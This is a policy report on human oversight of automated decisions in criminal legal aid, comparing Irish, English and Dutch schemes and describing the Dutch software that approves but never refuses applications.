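# Human oversight of AI in decisions on criminal legal aid

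## How criminal legal aid is decided and where software enters

Criminal legal aid is publicly funded legal advice and representation for a person suspected or accused of a crime. Under most schemes, eligibility depends on whether the person can afford a lawyer and whether the case calls for one. In some countries a judge decides, and in others a civil servant or a legal aid board does. Judges in the Irish District Court, which hears the less serious criminal charges, granted 98,617 legal aid certificates in 2025, up from 53,937 in 2015. These figures come from a parliamentary answer by the Minister for Justice, which appears in *Criminal Legal Aid*, a collection by the Law Society of Ireland, the solicitors' professional body.

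Numbers like these make the decision an obvious candidate for automation. Software could take in the application, check the applicant's income, recommend an outcome, or grant or refuse aid itself. Human oversight is any way people monitor, correct or stop such a system, from a caseworker checking one recommendation to an auditor reviewing a year of outcomes. People disagree about how much it protects applicants. Some would let software approve applications but never refuse them. Others want a person to decide every application, and sceptics doubt that a human reviewer catches enough errors to count as a safeguard at all.

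When aid is wrongly granted, the public pays for a lawyer the applicant was not entitled to. For the Irish District Court in 2025, dividing the year's spending of €40.7 million by the year's certificates gives a cost of about €410 per certificate. This figure is rough because some payments relate to certificates from earlier years. A person wrongly refused aid may face police questions, a prosecutor and a judge alone, and may have to decide how to plead without advice.

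Correcting a wrong refusal later does not put the applicant back where they started. A lawyer who arrives after a guilty plea has to try to undo the plea, and one who arrives after the trial has to find grounds for appeal. The Irish minister, Jim O'Callaghan, told parliament in May 2026 that District Court cases without legal aid averaged 133 days and just over three court appearances. These cases include defendants who paid for their own lawyer, so the averages do not describe unrepresented defendants alone. Still, they suggest that a review lasting a few months could easily finish after the case does.

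In 2026, many Irish solicitors, particularly in Dublin, withdrew from legal aid work over a new flat fee of €520 per accused person, and courts adjourned thousands of cases, according to The Irish Times' *Jim O'Callaghan insists he will not go back on new legal aid* (2026). The dispute was over pay, not refusals of aid, so it is poor evidence about wrong refusals. It is still a useful contrast, because a mass withdrawal of lawyers stops the courts and newspapers report it, whereas a case can simply go on after an official mistakenly refuses aid to one applicant.

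### The right and the two tests

The best-known European basis for the right to free legal assistance in criminal cases is Article 6(3)(c) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Ireland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. It gives everyone charged with a criminal offence the right to defend themselves in person or through a lawyer of their choosing, and to have that lawyer free if they lack the means to pay and "the interests of justice so require". These two conditions are the usual tests for criminal legal aid.

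The means test checks whether the applicant's income and, in some schemes, capital are low enough to qualify. The interests of justice test checks whether the charge, the case or the person's situation makes a lawyer necessary. In *Quaranta v Switzerland* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights assessed the interests of justice by looking at the seriousness of the offence and the possible sentence, the complexity of the case, and the personal situation of the accused, a young man with a history of drug use. In *Benham v United Kingdom* (1996), it held that the interests of justice in principle call for legal representation where a person's liberty is at stake.

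Directive (EU) 2016/1919, the European Union's law on legal aid for suspects and accused persons, lets member states apply a means test, a merits test (its name for the interests of justice test) or both. Anyone who is in detention, or is brought before a judge for a decision on detention, passes the merits test automatically. When a person qualifies for aid, states must grant it without undue delay, and at the latest before the police question that person. They must also notify applicants in writing if they refuse aid in full or in part.

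The directive as adopted binds the Netherlands but not Ireland, Denmark or the United Kingdom, which took no part in its adoption. An applicant in Dublin therefore relies on the Convention, Irish statute and the Irish Constitution. In *Legal Aid* (2023), a written answer in Dáil Éireann, the lower house of the Irish parliament, the then Minister for Justice described the Criminal Justice (Legal Aid) Act 1962 as giving effect to a constitutional right.

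The wording of the Irish tests leaves much to the court's judgment. Applicants must satisfy the court that they cannot afford to pay for a lawyer themselves. The court must also find that legal aid is essential in the interests of justice because of the "gravity of the charge" or "exceptional circumstances". It has to weigh the cost of a defence and the needs of the particular person, and the wording gives no figure for either.

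The effect of the tests can also depend on which court hears the case. In the magistrates' courts, the lower criminal courts of England and Wales, a defendant must pass both tests to get legal aid. The legal blog obiterj (2026) pointed out in March 2026 that the government's Courts and Tribunals Bill would bring many more trials into those courts, for "either-way" offences that can go either to magistrates or to the Crown Court. The blogger expected that many defendants on serious charges would have to pay for a lawyer or defend themselves. This is a commentator's forecast without numbers behind it, but each case that moves to the magistrates' courts would subject another defendant to both tests.

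Elsewhere legislators have removed tests altogether for some cases. The Scottish Legal Aid Board's *Automatic legal aid for summary proceedings, duty solicitors and appointed solicitors* is part of a set of guidance on "automatic" criminal legal aid. The set covers solemn proceedings (the more serious Scottish cases), identification parades, certain cases involving mental health, sexual offences or vulnerable witnesses, and new prosecutions for the same or a similar offence. "Automatic" here means that the law makes aid available in the listed situations. When software automates a decision, the law still sets a test, and a program works out whether the applicant passes it. A legislature that wants fewer wrong refusals can remove the test for some cases, as Scotland has, without buying any software.

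The Bar of Ireland's *General Scheme of the Criminal Justice (Legal Aid) Bill 2023*, a submission to the Irish parliament's justice committee, similarly proposed that the law acknowledge that some cases always meet the interests of justice test, such as trials on indictment (for the more serious charges). It cited English regulations from 2013 that already assume this for various cases.

### Who decides

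Under Ireland's 1962 Act, a judge decides whether to grant legal aid, and the applicant has to persuade the judge that both tests are met. The Act makes no provision for recipients to contribute to the cost or repay it.

In England and Wales the decision belongs to an official, the Director of Legal Aid Casework, whose office parliament created in 2012. Ministers may give the Director general guidance, but not guidance about an individual application. In practice the Director delegates decisions to caseworkers, who pass difficult ones upwards. The Legal Aid Agency's *Director of Legal Aid Casework annual report 2024-25* (2025) says that around 900 staff decide individual civil and criminal cases, with a National Criminal Applications Team on the criminal side. An applicant can ask for an internal review.

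In the Netherlands, a public body called the Legal Aid Board (Raad voor Rechtsbijstand) decides legal aid applications, which lawyers normally submit for their clients. The Board already uses rule-based software to approve some applications without a caseworker's assessment.

These arrangements affect how easily software can be introduced. An English caseworker or a Dutch board works from an application file, which a program can also read. An agency could automate the English decision by changing one step in an office process. An Irish judge decides as part of a court case and can ask the accused questions, so parliament would have to move at least part of the decision out of the courtroom before it could be automated.

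### The Irish scheme of 2023

In July 2023 the Irish government published the General Scheme of the Criminal Justice (Legal Aid) Bill, an outline from which drafters would write the Bill itself. The Bill's main purpose is to transfer the administration of criminal legal aid from the Department of Justice to Ireland's Legal Aid Board, which is separate from the Dutch body of the same name.

The Department of Justice's *Means tested Criminal Legal Aid can be withdrawn or cut from applicants* (2023) describes the proposed procedure. The accused would apply in writing or online and attach a statement of financial circumstances. The court would still grant the aid, but could make it subject to a further assessment of income by the Board. It could also refer anyone who fails or refuses to supply financial information to the Board. The Board could then advise the court that the applicant can pay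 some of the costs, and the court would make the final decision. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information about their finances would risk a fine of €4,000 or six months in prison.

A slow assessment by the Board costs the state some money if a lawyer can start work in the meantime, but the accused has to wait if the lawyer does. The Bar of Ireland predicted "very lengthy setbacks" where a court refers an applicant to the Board. It argued that it would be unfair to let the prosecution advance significantly before aid is decided, and asked for fixed timelines.

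It also found a gap in the protection against going ahead without a lawyer. Under the scheme, once the accused has accepted a legal aid certificate, "a trial" should not continue unless they have representation. Read literally, this means earlier steps could still go ahead without a lawyer, including the choice of trial court and a guilty plea. The barristers wanted the rule to cover any substantive step. They added that if the new procedure caused delay, the rule would also have to protect people still waiting for a decision.

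Barristers have a financial interest because they earn fees under the scheme, and in the submission they announced a one-day withdrawal of services over pay. They deferred to defence solicitors on the details of the application process. Their predictions of delay are based on reasoning about the text, since nobody has run the procedure. The point about guilty pleas follows from what the provision covers, so it does not depend on a prediction.

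The legislation has moved slowly. In April 2017 an earlier minister told parliament that drafting of a Criminal Justice (Legal Aid) Bill was "at an advanced stage", in a written answer to the deputy Jim O'Callaghan, who is now the minister responsible (Dáil Éireann, 2017). The parliamentary justice committee considered the 2023 scheme in October of that year. In May 2026 O'Callaghan still referred to the general scheme when describing the Bill, and spoke of the Bill in the future tense.

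The fee dispute then reached the High Court, where Judge Mary Rose Gearty ruled on 3 November 2026 that key elements of the minister's new payment rules were outside his powers under the 1962 Act, as reported in The Irish Times' *Minister intends to appeal ruling that legal-aid payments scheme 'unfair' and 'illogical'* (2026). The case concerned what solicitors earn and did not affect who qualifies for aid. The ruling is evidence that the 1962 Act was still the governing law in late 2026 and that the referral to the Board was still only a proposal.

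### The kinds of software

Arguments about "AI" in legal aid often run together programs that work, and fail, in quite different ways.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written and does not learn from data. Under a simple rule, for example, anyone who receives a particular welfare benefit might pass the means test. An official can read the rule and check it against the law. If the rule is wrong, it produces the same error for every applicant it applies to, so the harm is widespread but fairly easy to trace once someone notices.

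A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data. One kind, the predictive model, uses past cases to estimate a probability from the features of a new one, such as the chance that a caseworker would have approved the application. Such a model reproduces patterns in officials' decisions, which may differ from what the applicants were entitled to. If officials wrongly refused people with irregular earnings, a model built on those decisions will tend to recommend refusing such people again.

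A large language model is another machine-learning system, trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. It can summarise a charge sheet, translate an applicant's answers or draft a letter. Its typical error is a fluent statement with no basis in the file.

Any of these might only put papers in order, might recommend a decision, or might make the decision with no person involved. If a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, the arrangement has a human in the loop. The kind of software and the role of the person are separate choices, so an agency could combine a plain set of written rules with no human at all, or a very complex model with a judge who reads every file.

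### One application from start to finish

One hypothetical applicant is a man whom the police arrest for assault on a Friday night and bring to court in custody the next morning. He speaks little of the local language and works irregular shifts.

The first step is *intake*, when someone turns the applicant's situation into an application. A rule-based form can prevent submission until every field is filled, which helps a lawyer in an office but may block an applicant who has no papers with him. A predictive model could sort the morning's applications by urgency. A language model could translate the applicant's spoken answers and fill in the form. The risk of mistranslation is easy to miss because the wrong answer enters the file as the applicant's own statement. In Ireland, a reckless false statement about money would become an offence under the 2023 scheme.

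The Bar of Ireland questioned the scheme's requirement that everyone apply in writing or electronically. It doubted how practical this would be for people who do not get bail at the police station and come to their first hearing in custody. It raised the same doubt about people with disabilities, people with literacy problems and people who are not native speakers, and asked for separate provision for applicants who lack mental capacity. Later human review does not help people if these obstacles keep them from applying.

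The next step is the *identity check*. A rule-based program can compare a name, a date of birth and an official number with a register, but this matching can fail when officials have transliterated a name in several ways. A machine-learning system might compare a face with a photograph or flag a suspected duplicate, and a language model that accepts images could read the details off a document. The worst error at this stage is probably a false match, which attaches another person's record to the applicant. If that record shows a good salary, the next step will result in a refusal even though the arithmetic is correct.

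For the *means test*, rule-based software can add up income and compare the total with a limit, provided the scheme has one. Language models could extract figures from payslips and bank statements, which matters for an applicant whose pay changes from week to week. A predictive model could estimate which financial statements are likely to be incomplete and select those for closer checking. Under the Irish scheme, the court would refer an applicant for assessment where it considered this warranted, and a risk score could come to determine what counts as warranted with little notice. Nobody has proposed this, but the technology would allow it. Even in England and Wales, where regulations closely govern the assessment, changes in November 2024 gave the Director discretion to disregard certain payments, so the calculation sometimes involves judgment.

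The *interests of justice test* is harder to automate. Written rules can handle clear factors, such as detention or a trial on indictment, that count in favour of granting aid. A predictive model could estimate the likelihood of a prison sentence from the outcomes of similar charges. A language model could summarise the charge and the applicant's own account, then propose a decision. But the test includes "exceptional circumstances" because legislators could not list everything in advance. An applicant who cannot follow the proceedings may need a lawyer even on a charge that rarely leads to prison, and a model built to predict sentences is not designed to identify that need.

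This stage also raises a confidentiality problem. The Irish scheme includes "the nature of the defence" among the matters relevant to the test. The Bar of Ireland saw no connection between a person's defence and their entitlement to legal aid, and insisted that an application must not become a pretext for infringing the rights of the defence. Software that invites free-text answers strengthens this objection, because an applicant without a lawyer may type, or dictate to a translation tool, an account of the alleged events that any lawyer would have told them not to disclose.

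The next step is the *decision*, which a person or software can make. A rule-based program can issue a grant when every condition is met and pass all other files to a caseworker. A predictive model's score could serve as a recommendation, or as the decision itself if the agency sets a cut-off. A language model could draft a written recommendation, which a busy reader may find more persuasive than a number. How far the law permits a refusal without a person's involvement is a separate question, but even a person who formally makes the decision may have little means of checking it. Under the Irish scheme, the Board would recommend whether an applicant must contribute, and a judge would decide. If software at the Board had produced the assessment, the judge would have little to review unless the Board also sent the underlying papers.

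The last step is the *notice*. Rule-based systems have long filled in standard letters, which can name the condition the applicant failed. A predictive model offers less to put in the letter, because its score doesn't explain the decision. A language model can write reasons in plain words and in the applicant's own language, but those reasons can be plausible without matching the actual grounds of the decision. An applicant who challenges them may then be arguing against the wrong grounds. The 2023 scheme would oblige Irish courts to give written reasons for a refusal, and the barristers warned that this too could add to delay, so the temptation to use a language model could be strong.

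By the decision stage, a mistake made earlier in this sequence looks like a fact. The caseworker or judge sees an income figure and a translated statement, and would have to go back to the payslip or the interpreter to find the mistake. A reviewer who checks only whether the outcome follows from the file will conclude that the man was correctly refused legal aid.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

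An online service called Apply for Criminal Legal Aid has received all criminal legal aid applications in England and Wales since 6 August 2024. At the time of its report, the Legal Aid Agency was still working to show lawyers the outcomes on screen. The agency describes Apply as a service for processing applications and says that caseworkers make the decisions. Depending on such a service also carries risk, as the agency found when a criminal attack on its digital systems forced it to change its procedures to keep legal aid and payments going.

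The Dutch Legal Aid Board goes further by having software grant some applications automatically. The software follows written rules and does not use machine learning.

In Ireland, even the online application form is still a proposal. In an opinion piece, *Human oversight key to fair use of AI in legal aid*, Twiggs and Egleston (2024), two policy staff at the Law Society of Ireland, expected that rising costs would make AI "enticing to administrators seeking financial savings". They were thinking mainly of document analysis and legal research, but they also considered a system that helps decide whether an applicant qualifies. They thought such a system would count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, then still in preparation, with a possible exception if it only supported human judgment. They described no system in operation.

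No machine-learning system is publicly known to grant or refuse criminal legal aid in any country, though an agency could be using a risk score or a language model internally without having announced it. With no known system to study, nobody has published a measurement of how often a caseworker or judge corrects a model's recommendation in these decisions. Any estimate has to rely on studies of other kinds of decisions, where the reviewers, the time available and the consequences of a mistake may be different.

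## The case for automating approvals but never refusals

An agency can let software grant any application that meets every condition on a list and pass all the others to a member of staff, who may grant or refuse them. The Dutch Legal Aid Board has worked this way since 2012, and its system is the closest thing to a practical trial of the idea in criminal legal aid.

The argument starts from the point that a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong grant. If software can only grant legal aid, nearly all of its own errors will be the less harmful kind.

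Figures from England and Wales and from Ireland give a sense of scale. The Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the courts minister for England and Wales, Sarah Sackman, telling MPs in June 2026 that 97% of people who apply for legal aid receive it. She was answering a question about the magistrates' courts. Suppose an agency granted every application unread, and the other 3% were all truly ineligible. At the Irish cost of roughly €410 per certificate, the wrong grants would cost about €12 per application. Reading every file would save money only if it cost less than that per application, even if the applicant's wait is given no value.

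This sum combines figures from two countries, and it assumes that the same people would apply if nobody checked. Without checks, some people on good incomes would probably apply too, and some lawyers would probably ask fewer questions about money. So the argument holds only if approval has real conditions and there is a real chance of a check afterwards.

Caseworkers grant most of the applications they read. If software approved the clearest ones, caseworkers could spend longer on applicants with irregular earnings or an illness that the charge sheet doesn't mention. Applying written rules also makes decisions more consistent, since two caseworkers may interpret the same payslips differently.

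Automatic approval may also weaken the Legal Aid Agency's incentive to refuse applications. Legal Futures' *MPs urge complete overhaul of both civil and criminal legal aid* reports that in 2021 MPs criticised the government for asking the agency to put its "error rate" ahead of access to justice. The Public Law Project's *No system at all* summarises a similar criticism by the Justice Committee in 2026. An agency held to account mainly for wrong payments has a reason to refuse when in doubt. Automatic approval would remove that incentive in clear cases, though staff would still handle the doubtful ones.

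### Pressure on money and staff

The Dutch legal aid profession is losing lawyers and struggling to recruit new ones. In *Additional funding for legal aid as early as 2026* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands attributes this to an ageing workforce, limited awareness among law students, a negative image and low pay, and promises higher fees from 2026. Faster approval can reduce the unpaid paperwork that makes the work unattractive, though it doesn't produce more lawyers.

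English lawyers make the same complaint about paperwork. Rohini Jana of the Legal Aid Practitioners Group told MPs that legal aid providers spend about two hours a day, a quarter of their working day, on tasks they cannot bill, as reported in Legal Futures' *“High trust” legal aid model could cut bureaucracy*. She proposed that anyone who receives universal credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, should automatically count as in financial need. A program could easily apply that rule.

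At the same hearing, Richard Miller, head of justice at the Law Society, the solicitors' body for England and Wales, argued for a "high trust" model like the Dutch one. After the attack on its systems, the Legal Aid Agency had to let lawyers take many decisions that officials used to take, and Miller wanted lawyers to keep some of that freedom. The Law Society's *Justice Select Committee inquiry on access to justice* adds that such a model could reduce the agency's costs. The Law Society is partly arguing for its members' interests, since they would benefit from lighter checks.

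Some English evidence counts against automating approvals. Lawyers in England and Wales already decide certain civil legal aid applications themselves, mostly for initial advice. Khan and Parekh (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Legal Aid Systems*, a study for the government's review of civil legal aid, note that the rate of incorrect claims is higher in this work than in other parts of legal aid. They don't say how much higher, and an incorrect claim doesn't necessarily mean that an ineligible person was granted aid.

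The Justice Committee's *Access to Justice*, published in July 2026, recommended piloting the high-trust model. The government did not commit to running a pilot, according to Legal Futures' *MPs “deeply concerned” by government's approach to legal aid* (2026).

These English proposals would give lawyers more authority, and none of them requires software to decide anything. The summary of the Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) covers courts, tribunals, prisons, probation and "supporting services", and names court backlogs, support for victims and rehabilitation as areas where AI could help. It doesn't mention decisions on who gets legal aid, although "supporting services" could include them.

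Automation would also leave the income limits unchanged. In the magistrates' courts the gross income limit is £22,325, so a single person who works full time on the minimum wage earns too much. The government has not raised the means-test threshold since 2009, according to the New Law Journal's *Report lays bare ‘shocking’ state of legal aid* (2026). With one-way automation, applicants above the limit would go to a caseworker, who would have to refuse most of them.

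### How the Dutch system grants an application

The Dutch software works only within an arrangement called High Trust. Lawyers had complained that applying for legal aid took too much time and paperwork, so the Board tried a lighter procedure with reputable firms in 2009 and extended it in phases from 2011. Lawyers who join agree to follow the Board's administrative rules, and in return they no longer send supporting documents, such as financial statements, with each application.

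Under the *Algemene voorwaarden High Trust Eén-op-één-controle* (2021), the Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's terms for smaller offices, the lawyer judges whether a case qualifies for legal aid, and the Raad (the Board) checks that judgment afterwards. A lawyer in doubt can call a helpdesk or agree with the Board to get a decision in advance. According to the *Algemeen toevoegbeleid*, the Board's general policy on grants, a member of its staff writes the description of the legal interest at stake in ordinary applications, but the lawyer writes it under High Trust.

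The lawyer then submits the application online, and the software tests whether the lawyer meets the Board's conditions and whether the client is eligible. The Board describes this step in the Algorithm Register's *Add-on dispenser*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. (The odd title is a machine translation of the Dutch name for the software that issues grants.) Staff take over at this point if:

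- the lawyer is not registered with the Board, or no longer is;
- the applicant or the applicant's partner has no citizen service number, the Dutch identity number;
- the details in the application don't match the population register;
- the person seeking legal aid has died;
- the applicant has an address abroad;
- the application is handwritten.

An application that passes these tests may still go to staff if:

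- the tax authority has no record of the applicant's income;
- the case is connected with another case;
- the lawyer has reported something unusual about the applicant's finances.

If none of this applies, the software issues the grant. Otherwise an employee assesses the application and, usually within a few weeks, approves or rejects it, so the software never rejects anyone.

The Board lists the information that the software uses: names, identity numbers, dates of birth, addresses, gender, family situation, details of a partner and of the opposing party, and the prosecutor's case number in criminal matters. The list contains nothing about the seriousness of the charge or the likely sentence, so the software in effect relies on the lawyer's assessment that the case deserves a lawyer at public expense. The Dutch experience therefore provides evidence about automating the means test and a set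 of administrative checks, but hardly any about automating the interests of justice test.

The Board says that assessment is "often" automatic and gives no percentage in the register. Khan and Parekh report that at the end of 2020 more than three-quarters of legal aid certificates came under High Trust. The share approved by software must be smaller, because staff will have handled some of those applications after one of the conditions above stopped them. The Board's published figures don't show how much smaller.

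Applicants seem to get faster decisions. According to Board data in the same study, an application takes seven weeks on average, but seven to ten working days when it is complete and comes from a trusted provider. The software does not explain the whole difference, because High Trust also removes documents that staff would otherwise have to read, and complicated cases probably make up more of the slower group. The study did not include a full review of the scheme.

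### Criminal cases and court orders

Criminal applications go through the same software as civil ones, so the data include the prosecutor's case number. The processing times and the published error rates do not separate the two, so any statement about how well the system works in criminal cases is partly a guess.

Some criminal defendants don't depend on this route. When a court orders that a person must have a lawyer, it often sends the order to the Board digitally, and the Board processes it automatically. The Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's *Vragen over (digi)lasten van de rechtbank en last opzoeken in Mijn RvR* tells lawyers that an employee sometimes has to correct a defect in the order by hand first, which takes time. In these cases, the software is carrying out a decision that a judge has already made.

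Lawyers also work a duty rota (*piket*), which the Board pays for through separate claims. These routes matter because even a seven-day decision would be too slow for someone like the man in the earlier example, who is in court the morning after his arrest. The fast approval route is more useful to a suspect who is at home waiting for a hearing.

### The check afterwards

The Board's checks on High Trust cases depend on the size of the office. Offices that make up to 50 applications a year must send supporting documents when they claim payment, and staff check each case. Larger offices get the grant and the payment automatically and keep the files for a later audit. Khan and Parekh report that 2,575 firms took part in High Trust in early 2024, 44% under the case-by-case method and 56% under the sample method.

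An Excel script draws the sample, so that employees have no say in which files are selected. The Algorithm Register's *Sampler* gives the target as 10% of an office's cases, with a minimum of 20. The script favours cases with high fees and always includes those above €3,500. If it selects fewer than two files for any lawyer in the office, the Board adds more of that lawyer's files. An employee then examines the contents of the files.

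If an office has 400 cases in the period under review, 12 of them wrong, and staff check 40, there is about a 28% chance that they see none of the wrong cases and about a 66% chance that they see no more than one. For simplicity, these figures assume a simple random sample, in which every case has the same chance of selection. The first wrong case stays out of the sample with probability 360/400, the second then with probability 359/399, and so on down to 349/389 for the twelfth. Multiplying the twelve fractions gives the 28%.

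More frequent audits make detection more likely. Offices with 400 or more applications a year have four audits a year. If the minimum of 20 applies to each audit, an office with exactly 400 cases a year would have 80 of them checked, and the chance of missing all 12 would fall to about 7%. The actual sample also favours high-fee cases, so it catches expensive mistakes more reliably than a simple random sample would, but it is less reliable for low-fee cases.

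The results look steady. Between 2013 and 2021, an average of 88% of samples had an error rate below 5%, 8% had one between 5% and 10%, and 4% had a higher rate. The hypothetical office above, with 3% of its cases wrong, would probably be in the lowest-error group.

As they stand, these rates can't show that the software rarely makes mistakes. The Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's *Beoordeling van bevindingen* (2024) instructs the staff who examine the samples to leave the Board's own mistakes out of an office's error rate, and gives a mistake by the approval software as an example. It also excludes cases where the applicant's own contribution was too high. The error rate therefore mainly measures how much lawyers have overclaimed. The instruction dates from 2024, and the rules behind the earlier figures may have been different.

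When staff find that a lawyer was wrong to apply, the lawyer usually bears the cost. Under the terms for smaller offices, the Board sets the fee to zero if the case did not qualify and the lawyer had no assurance from the Board that it did. The grant stays in place, and the lawyer may not bill the client. This strongly supports automating only approvals, because the accused person keeps a lawyer even when the system makes its most likely mistake, which is approving a case that does not qualify.

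The protection is weaker when the mistake concerns income. Once the tax authority has established the applicant's income and assets for the year of the application, the Board can decide again on entitlement and recover the fee if the applicant turns out to have had no right to legal aid, according to a list of powers in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2023). A decision by the Dutch identity-data agency, RvIG (2022), lets the Board consult the population register about people who owe it the fee for legal aid. Together these suggest that an approved applicant may eventually get a bill, though that is still better than facing trial without a lawyer.

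### How an approval can do harm

Dutch applicants often have to pay part of the cost themselves, and the grant includes a decision on how much. If that amount is too high, an applicant approved by the software is still worse off than the law intended. In one example in the Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's instruction, a client pays €800. Someone who can't pay that much may give up on the lawyer, even though the records would still show a grant.

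This can happen, for example, when the applicant holds a document that gives a discount but the lawyer forgets to tick the box, a case the instruction describes. Nothing on the form looks wrong, so the software would not send it to staff. If the case is in the sample, the Board corrects the lawyer's fee and assumes that the lawyer will pay the client back.

The Board corrects only the cases in its sample, so the client depends on their case being selected. Staff leave other cases alone even if these may contain the same mistake, and if they happen to find an error outside the sample, they only inform the lawyer. Staff do report software mistakes to their manager, who could have them fixed for future cases. But under this procedure, earlier applicants with the same problem would get no correction unless they were also in the sample or complained.

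Old income data can cause a similar problem. Under the instruction, for example, staff handling a minor's application should request the parents' income from two years earlier, but can switch to another year. If a parent has since lost a job, the older figure makes the family look better off than it is, and somebody has to notice this and ask for a different year.

An easy improvement would be to treat an approval with a high contribution as a partial refusal and send it to a caseworker. That would keep to the spirit of the rule that software may only decide in the applicant's favour. Some decisions would take longer, and the Board would have to choose the amount at which a contribution counts as high.

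### Who has to wait

Each condition that makes the software pass an application to staff is sensible, since the software can't verify the facts involved, but together they mean the fast route mostly serves settled residents with orderly records. An applicant without a Dutch identity number is likely to be a recent arrival, a visitor or someone without legal residence. A name that officials have spelled in two ways can cause a mismatch with the population register. People who work informally may have no income on record with the tax authority, and people who live across the border have foreign addresses.

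The Board says these applicants wait "slightly longer" and still get a decision within the legal deadline. That may be acceptable in a dispute with a landlord, but a few weeks without a lawyer in a criminal case can have some of the effects of a refusal. Court-ordered appointments and duty lawyers limit this damage, though they don't cover every suspect.

Applicants whose files still go to staff could get decisions sooner than before, because staff should reach those files faster if software handles the easy ones. This only works if the agency keeps its staff. If it uses automation to cut posts, most applicants could get faster decisions while the rest wait longer than before. Without waiting times for both groups before and after 2012, it is impossible to say which has happened in the Netherlands.

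Ireland's proposed scheme suggests a possible remedy, in which the court could grant aid first and have the applicant's income assessed later. A Dutch-style system could do the same by issuing a provisional grant whenever it can't confirm someone's identity or income. This would produce some additional wrong grants, a mistake that supporters of this position already accept.

### Refusals remain a human problem

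Automating only approvals does not guarantee the quality of refusals. Staff still make those decisions, and they may be hurried or mistaken, as they were before automation.

The software could change how staff see the applications they receive. Suppose 97 of every 100 applicants qualify, and the software correctly approves 80 of them. Staff then review the remaining 20, of which three should fail, so the share of failures in their files rises from 3% to 15%. A caseworker may respond by reading more carefully, or may start to treat a file's arrival as a sign that something is wrong with it. Nobody has measured which happens at the Dutch Board.

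The sample check covers only grants, so it will never include a person whom an employee wrongly refused or one whose lawyer never applied. Under High Trust the lawyer loses the fee if a case turns out not to qualify, so a cautious lawyer may turn away a client whose claim looks doubtful but is good. The Board's helpdesk reduces this risk for lawyers who use it. Even so, part of the decision to refuse has moved from the Board, which must give a decision that the applicant can challenge, to a conversation in a law office.

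A high approval rate can leave out many people, as English figures show. While 97% of applicants succeed, 48% of defendants in the magistrates' courts on summary charges that can lead to prison had no representation, the committee's chair told Sackman, using data about three years old. Sackman replied that some may have chosen to defend themselves. Others will have known that they earned too much, or had nobody to make the application. A program that immediately approves every good application does not help people who never apply.

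### Whether the approvals count as solely automated decisions

The Board has reviewed its software and concluded that it involves no fully automated decision-making in the sense of Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection rule that restricts such decisions. It published this conclusion in the Algorithm Register without its reasoning. In support, the Board could cite the lawyer who assesses each case before applying, the employees who make every refusal, and the audits.

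The argument against this view is that no human takes part in deciding an individual approval. No one at the Board reads the application before the grant takes effect, and the Board writes that the decision is "automatically issued". The grant has legal effects, since it entitles the applicant to a lawyer at public expense and can oblige the applicant to pay a contribution. An audit months later can't make up for the lack of human involvement, and for larger offices it covers only a fraction of cases. The employees who handle refusals take no part in approvals.

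That leaves the lawyer, who does exercise judgment about the merits of the case but acts for the client and has no authority to decide on the Board's behalf. Critics have also attacked the scheme on this ground. In Rechtbank Oost-Brabant's *ECLI:NL:RBOBR:2020:1959* (2020), a dispute over legal aid grants, a lawyer argued that High Trust lets lawyers more or less award the subsidy to themselves, without a proper basis in statute. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such matters, has accepted in another case that the Board may revise fees under the scheme afterwards.

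If the lawyer is the decision-maker, the Board can defend itself better under Article 22 but has more difficulty explaining who holds its statutory power. If the Board is the decision-maker, it is difficult to identify who there makes the decision. Most applicants have no reason to care, because they got what they asked for, but it matters a good deal to an applicant with an excessive contribution whether the law gives a right to have a person look at the calculation.

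## The case for a human decision in every application

Many applicants under the Dutch scheme get a lawyer without any official having read their application. People who want a human decision in every case object to these automatic approvals as well as to automatic refusals. They accept software that sorts papers, adds up income or drafts a recommendation, as long as an official or a judge makes the decision before anything takes effect.

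In 2024, Twiggs and Egleston warned against letting AI decide on individual rights without supervision in Irish legal aid. Of the safeguards they listed, they put most weight on human oversight, with clear procedures for a person to step in and prevent harm. Read strictly, their proposal does not require a human decision in every case, because a supervisor with the power to step in could still leave most applications to the software.

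The Legal Aid Agency in England and Wales states in its April 2025 privacy notice that it takes no solely automated decisions and that the overall decision on an application "will always be made by a human decision maker". That person may work for the agency or for a legal aid firm with delegated authority. The word "overall" leaves room for software to do part of the work, such as calculating income. This is the agency's own policy, which it could change without asking parliament.

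In October 2026 the Law Society of England and Wales published a report on agentic AI, which is software that takes a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the researchers interviewed 19 people working at the forefront of legal AI and 11 experts on the justice system. They expected machines to move from assisting human decisions to acting under human supervision, making it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision that results from a long chain of human and machine steps. According to *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (TLT, 2026), a law firm's summary, the Law Society now sees its role as setting boundaries, including where human judgment and accountability must remain. The report is a forecast about courts and tribunals in general, and nobody has yet deployed such agents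 in the justice system.

Senior English judges hold a similar view. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, said in October 2026 that AI must not determine the outcome of a case and that judges must check and approve every AI output they use. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, wanted AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). He also warned against tools that forecast outcomes, because they could be biased. Neither man was writing about legal aid decisions, but a model that predicts a prison sentence in order to decide who needs a lawyer is the sort of tool Leveson warned against.

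### Why a person should decide

A person can ask about something missing from the file. The man in the earlier example speaks little of the local language, and an official who talks to him for two minutes will notice. A program will take this into account only if the form has a field for it and someone has filled it in correctly.

A second reason is discretion, such as the Irish test's allowance for exceptional circumstances. A rule-based program can only account for circumstances its designers thought of, and a predictive model has few examples of rare ones to learn from.

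Applicants also need someone who is accountable for the decision. A manager can question a caseworker who wrongly refuses aid, and a court can ask the agency to justify the refusal. When software makes the decision, the agency may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the data it received, and both may blame the lawyer who filled in the form.

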